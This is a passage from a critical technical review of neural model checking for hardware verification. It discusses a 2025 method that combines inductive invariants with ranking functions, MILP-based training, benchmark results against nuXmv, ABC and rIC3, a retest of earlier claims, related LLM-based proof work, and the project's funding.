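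Training starts from random data, so a second run could succeed where the first failed, but the paper lists only one time per task. In the paper's checklist, Giacobbe and colleagues argue that error bars do not usually apply to formal verification tools, which must be correct. That is true of the proofs, but run times and success rates can still vary. They usually set the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to 0.1, but sometimes chose one of four other values. They call this minimal tuning, which seems fair, but they report no comparable adjustment of the rival tools. They also don't say whether the run times include failed attempts with other learning rates.

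The experiments only test proving that designs meet their specifications. Giacobbe and colleagues report no results on designs with bugs, where a conventional model checker could return a counterexample and the neural method could not. The comparison therefore leaves out the main task of an engineer who is looking for bugs.

### Two versions of the claim

The abstract on the NeurIPS poster page is more modest than the final one. On the poster page, Giacobbe and colleagues say their method scales better than the academic tools in most experiments, but performs "comparably to the leading commercial tool in nearly half of the cases". In the final abstract, they write that it "outperforms the state-of-the-art academic and commercial model checkers" on standard hardware designs.

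The poster-page wording does not match the published run times, in which the neural method beats tool X on 75% of the tasks. Either the experiments or the standard of comparison changed between the two versions. The final wording is accurate for the total solved in five hours, and for ABC and nuXmv it is accurate at every time limit in the table above. It is too broad for commercial tools, because one solved nothing, for reasons nobody has explained, and another did better than the neural method on the 141 tasks without the complex formulas.

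## The extension to safety properties, the retest and the reception

*Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* extended the method to safety properties by letting the network leave out states that a correct design never reaches. Giacobbe and colleagues also replaced the training procedure and tested the extended method on 634 tasks, including the 194 from 2024.

### One network for the invariant and the ranks

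The network still gives each product state a number V(s, q), which is now always an integer. Training also chooses a threshold κ. The proof has to satisfy two conditions:

1. For every initial state s of the design, V(s, q0) ≤ κ.
2. For every transition from (s, q) to (s′, q′), if V(s, q) ≤ κ, then V(s, q) ≥ V(s′, q′) + 1_F(q), with the same 1_F as in the 2024 method.

The set of all states where V is at most κ contains the initial states, by condition 1. No transition leaves the set, because condition 2 does not let V rise from a state in it, so the set is an inductive invariant. Inside it, V falls by at least 1 on every transition from a fair state, so V is a ranking function there. Condition 2 does not apply to states where V is above κ. The two-bit timer whose unused value 3 made the 2024 method fail is therefore no longer a problem, since the network can set V above κ when the timer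 holds that value.

Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate this with a six-bit counter, c, which starts at 0, rises by one each cycle and wraps from 63 back to 0. Signal a is on while c is below 60, and signal b is on only when c is 60. The specification is a U b. The automaton for its negation has three states:

- q0 is the starting state, and the automaton stays there while a is on and b is off. It is fair, because waiting forever for b would violate the specification.
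- q1 is where the automaton goes from q0 once b comes on. The specification then holds for good, so q1 is not fair.
- q2 is where the automaton goes from q0 if a and b are both off. The specification has then failed for good, so q2 is fair.

The automaton never leaves q1 or q2. Since q2 is fair, no ranking function can cover it. With κ = 61, the following values satisfy both conditions:

| Automaton state | c from 0 to 60 | c from 61 to 63 |
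|---|---|---|
| q0 (fair) | 61 − c | above 61 |
| q1 | 0 | 0 |
| q2 (fair) | above 61 | above 61 |

The run starts at c = 0 in q0 with value 61, which is the threshold. The value falls by one each cycle until it is 1 at c = 60. Then b comes on, the automaton moves to q1, and the value drops to 0 and stays there.

The formula 61 − c does not work for the whole q0 row. At c = 61 it gives 0, which would put that state inside the invariant, although its next step leads to q2. No other linear formula works, because the value has to fall at every step from c = 0 to c = 60, and a linear formula would keep falling after that. The network needs a switch that turns on at c = 61 and adds, say, 64. The values at 61, 62 and 63 are then 64, 63 and 62, all above κ.

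The new architecture provides such switches. One branch of the network computes several linear functions of the registers. The other branch is a small neural network that turns each function on or off, and V is the sum of the functions that are on. For the buffer controller in the 2024 paper, 1 + cnt could always stay on and 14 − 2cnt could come on only while the buffer fills. The sum is then 15 − cnt during filling and 1 + cnt during draining, as required.

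### Training that starts with no data

The 2025 method starts with an empty dataset, whereas the 2024 method began by simulating the design. Any network fits an empty dataset, so the first candidate might give every state the value 0. For the six-bit counter, the SMT solver would then return a step in q0 on which the value does not fall. The method adds this counterexample to the dataset, finds new weights and checks again, until the solver finds no more counterexamples. Each check uses a separate query for each pair of automaton states, so one round can produce several counterexamples.

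A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver, rather than gradient descent, finds the weights. Such a solver looks for numbers, some or all of them integers, that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A network with hidden layers doesn't directly fit this form, because it multiplies unknown weights by unknown neuron outputs. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore use hidden neurons that output only +1 or −1. Let w be a weight, P a bound on the size of all weights, and u a variable that is 1 if the neuron outputs +1 and 0 if it outputs −1. A new variable z can replace the product of weight and output under four linear inequalities:

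- −2P(1 − u) ≤ z − w ≤ 2P(1 − u)
- −2Pu ≤ z + w ≤ 2Pu

If u is 1, the first line forces z = w, and the second line always holds because neither z nor w can exceed P in absolute value. If u is 0, the second line forces z = −w.

The solver finds integer weights, so no rounding step can invalidate the proof. It can also establish that no weights within the bound fit the data, whereas a failure of gradient descent may only mean that it got stuck. When no such weights exist, the method enlarges the network. It starts with a linear function for each automaton state, then adds a hidden layer with one neuron, and widens this layer by one neuron at a time for up to five attempts. If every attempt fails, the question stays open, as it did in 2024.

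The full method, with hidden neurons, solved 87% of the tasks. When Giacobbe and colleagues allowed only linear functions, it solved 48%, each within nine seconds, and then made no further progress. Starting with 10, 25 or 50 random samples gave almost the same run times as starting with none.

The user still has to choose one setting, the bound P. The paper lists eight candidate values, five of which depend on the largest value any register can hold, but gives no rule for choosing among them.

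### Results on 634 tasks

Giacobbe and colleagues added an eleventh design, Blink, which toggles an LED whenever a counter wraps. They also wrote safety specifications and combined safety-and-liveness specifications for all eleven designs. For the serial transmitter, the safety specification requires the busy signal to be off while the transmitter waits and on while it sends. The combined specification requires that, without resets, a busy signal stays on until the transmitter returns to waiting, and that the transmitter does return.

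The competitors were ABC, nuXmv and rIC3, a newer tool built around IC3. Each tool again had five hours per task:

| Specifications | Tasks | 2025 method | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC | 2024 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 | – |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 | 172 |
| Combined | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 | – |
| All | 634 | 554 | 540 | 435 | 380 | – |

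In their conclusion, Giacobbe and colleagues claim "10% higher completion" than the best existing tools. Over the whole suite, the lead over nuXmv is 14 tasks, or about 3%. The lead is close to 10% only when the safety tasks are excluded, where the count is 364 against 334.

The speed advantage is much larger than the advantage in tasks solved. Giacobbe and colleagues compared their time on each task with that of the fastest other tool:

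| 2025 method was | Liveness tasks | Combined tasks |
|---|---|---|
| faster | 66% | 61% |
| at least 10 times faster | 46% | 52% |
| at least 100 times faster | 29% | 43% |
| at least 1,000 times faster | 11% | 36% |
| at least 10,000 times faster | 4% | 27% |

With a limit of seven seconds per task, the 2025 method solved as many liveness tasks as nuXmv did in five hours. On the combined tasks, it matched nuXmv with a limit of 56 seconds. The abstract's claim of "orders of magnitude faster" is therefore fair for a sizeable minority of these tasks, but another tool was at least as fast on about a third of the liveness tasks.

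There was little to gain on safety properties, since both the 2025 method and the fastest conventional tool finished within a second on 80% of the tasks. Giacobbe and colleagues write in their conference slides that they are "certainly not the fastest for pure safety".

The failures are oddly concentrated in four designs. The method solved all 20 liveness tasks for the I²C controller, but only 4 of the 20 safety tasks and 3 of the 20 combined ones. For Load-Store, whose counter rises and falls much like the buffer's, it solved all 48 safety and combined tasks but none of the 16 liveness tasks, 15 of which the 2024 method had solved. The remaining failures were on Blink and the 7-Segment display.

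Only two of the 80 failures were timeouts. In the others, the MILP solver, Gurobi, crashed, found no weights within the permitted limits, or returned a numerically invalid solution. The paper doesn't report which of these happened on Load-Store. Replacing Gurobi with the SMT solver Z3 raised the share of tasks solved from 87% to 96%, although Gurobi was on average seven times faster on the tasks it solved. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from Gurobi and its settings, and a user who can wait would solve more tasks with Z3.

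The method doesn't handle arrays of adjustable length, and the designs are still textbook circuits. Giacobbe and colleagues leave industrial-scale designs to future work and expect that handling them will require splitting a design into parts and proving each separately.

### The retest of the 2024 tasks

The 2025 experiments also repeated the 2024 comparison with academic tools. Leaving out Blink gives the scores on the original 194 liveness tasks:

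| Tool | Solved in 2024 | Solved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 method | – | 178 |
| 2024 method | 180 | 172 |
| nuXmv | 117 | 172 |
| rIC3 | – | 104 |
| ABC | 57 | 73 |
| Tool X (commercial) | 156 | not run |

The 2024 method had led nuXmv by 63 tasks, and in the retest they tie. Its lead at the one-hour mark, 162 tasks to 97 in 2024, disappeared too. The leads that Giacobbe and colleagues report for their new method after an hour are 12 percentage points over nuXmv and 13 over the 2024 method, which puts nuXmv a point ahead of the 2024 method. (These figures include Blink, on which the 2024 method solved nothing.)

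The 2024 method's results also changed in the retest. It solved 9 of the 10 VGA tasks, up from none in 2024, but only 3 of 14 tasks for the LCD controller and 10 of 17 for the thermocouple controller. In 2024 it had failed on just four tasks outside VGA. A switch to the 2024 variant that also solved nine VGA tasks can't explain these changes, because that variant failed on most of the benchmark.

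The 2025 machine had 16 processor threads and 64 GB of memory, double the 2024 figures. Giacobbe and colleagues used nuXmv 2.1.0 and translated the designs into its input language with EBMC 5.6. They then converted the result into a bit-level circuit for ABC and rIC3. They do not comment on the changed totals or say whether the tool versions and the translation differ from those of 2024.

The larger machine alone seems unlikely to explain why nuXmv solved 55 more tasks. In 2024, raising the time limit from one hour to five let it solve only 20 more, though the extra memory could matter if nuXmv had been running out. The cause is otherwise unknown, but running the old and new set-ups side by side and changing one thing at a time would identify it.

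Whatever the cause, the retest removes most of the 2024 evidence that the original method scales better than nuXmv. The 2025 method still solves six more tasks than nuXmv and is usually much faster. Of the 194 tasks, it fails only on the 16 for Load-Store, and the two neural methods together solve 193. How it compares with commercial tools is unknown, because Giacobbe and colleagues did not rerun tool X or tool Y. Since nuXmv's score changed, tool X might no longer solve 156 tasks either.

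### Citations and related work

Other researchers have mostly cited the work as one example of machine learning in verification. In *Learning Representations Through Contrastive Neural Model Checking*, Krsmanovic, Ghanem and colleagues (2025) describe the 2024 method as sound but aimed at "individual problem instances". This is accurate, since each task needs a new network and nothing learned on one design carries over to the next. Their model learns from 295,665 pairs of circuits and specifications and can be reused, but it finds circuits and specifications that probably match, whereas the method of Giacobbe and colleagues produces a proof.

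Language models can also help find such proofs. In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to write a ranking function for a C program, check it with a conventional verifier and return any errors to the model. This approach proved termination for 333 of 358 programs, while the established tool AProVE proved it for 282. They mention the 2025 method as related work but do not test it, because it targets hardware.

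Kroening and Tautschnig, two of the inventors of neural model checking, have also tried language models on hardware. *Large Lemma Miners* (Peled, Kroening, Tautschnig and colleagues, 2025) addresses safety properties that are true but not inductive. A single step from some unreachable state could violate such a property, so a proof needs additional facts, called lemmas, that rule the state out. Verification engineers often write these by hand. Peled and colleagues had six models from OpenAI and Anthropic propose lemmas, and used EBMC to check whether any combination of them completed the proof. If none did, they told the model which lemmas had failed and had it try again, for up to seven rounds.

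At least one model succeeded on 98 of 109 tasks, some of which used designs from the neural model checking benchmark. The best single model, Claude 4.7 Opus, solved 94. Peled and colleagues also classed 31 tasks as hard for conventional tools and solved 27 of them within an hour, while the commercial tool JasperGold solved 25. Their definition of "hard" was loose, since a task qualified if just one of three conventional tools struggled with it. All three timed out on only one of the 31 tasks, which the language models solved in 29 seconds. The result is still useful to an engineer who has access to only one of those tools. Unlike the 2025 neural method, this approach covers only safety properties.

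### Funding and Giacobbe's wider programme

Giacobbe and colleagues acknowledge support for the 2025 paper from an Amazon Research Award for "Neural Software Verification" and from the Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder.

Giacobbe sees hardware as one application of a broader idea. *Neural certificates* (Giacobbe, 2025), the abstract of a talk in Oxford that March, presents neural networks as proofs for software, probabilistic systems and control. Its case for them is that checking a proof is "much simpler than finding one". The 2024 hardware experiments don't fit this claim well, because the solver's check usually took longer than the training. Giacobbe is presumably comparing the check with finding a proof by conventional search, which may be harder still.

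Giacobbe also heads Zeroth Research, a non-profit organisation in Birmingham. Its undated funding proposal, *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*, is on Manifund, a website for funding such projects, and lists £1,168,007 from ARIA. The proposal mainly concerns systems in which software controls physical equipment, such as power grids and robots. Zeroth Research asks donors for a cash float because grant payments on two existing projects were in arrears. Manifund records a donation of $128,000. In a comment on the proposal, Giacobbe names the 2024 hardware paper as one of two that show the direction of the work. In the proposal, Zeroth Research describes the published results as preliminary and the rapid growth in the number of possible states as the team's biggest challenge.

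Software is another bottleneck. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025), who thanks Giacobbe as a long-term collaborator, surveys the wider field of neural certificates and writes that the field "surely" needs well-maintained tools for computing such proofs. Giacobbe and colleagues call their implementation of the 2025 hardware method a lightweight Python prototype.
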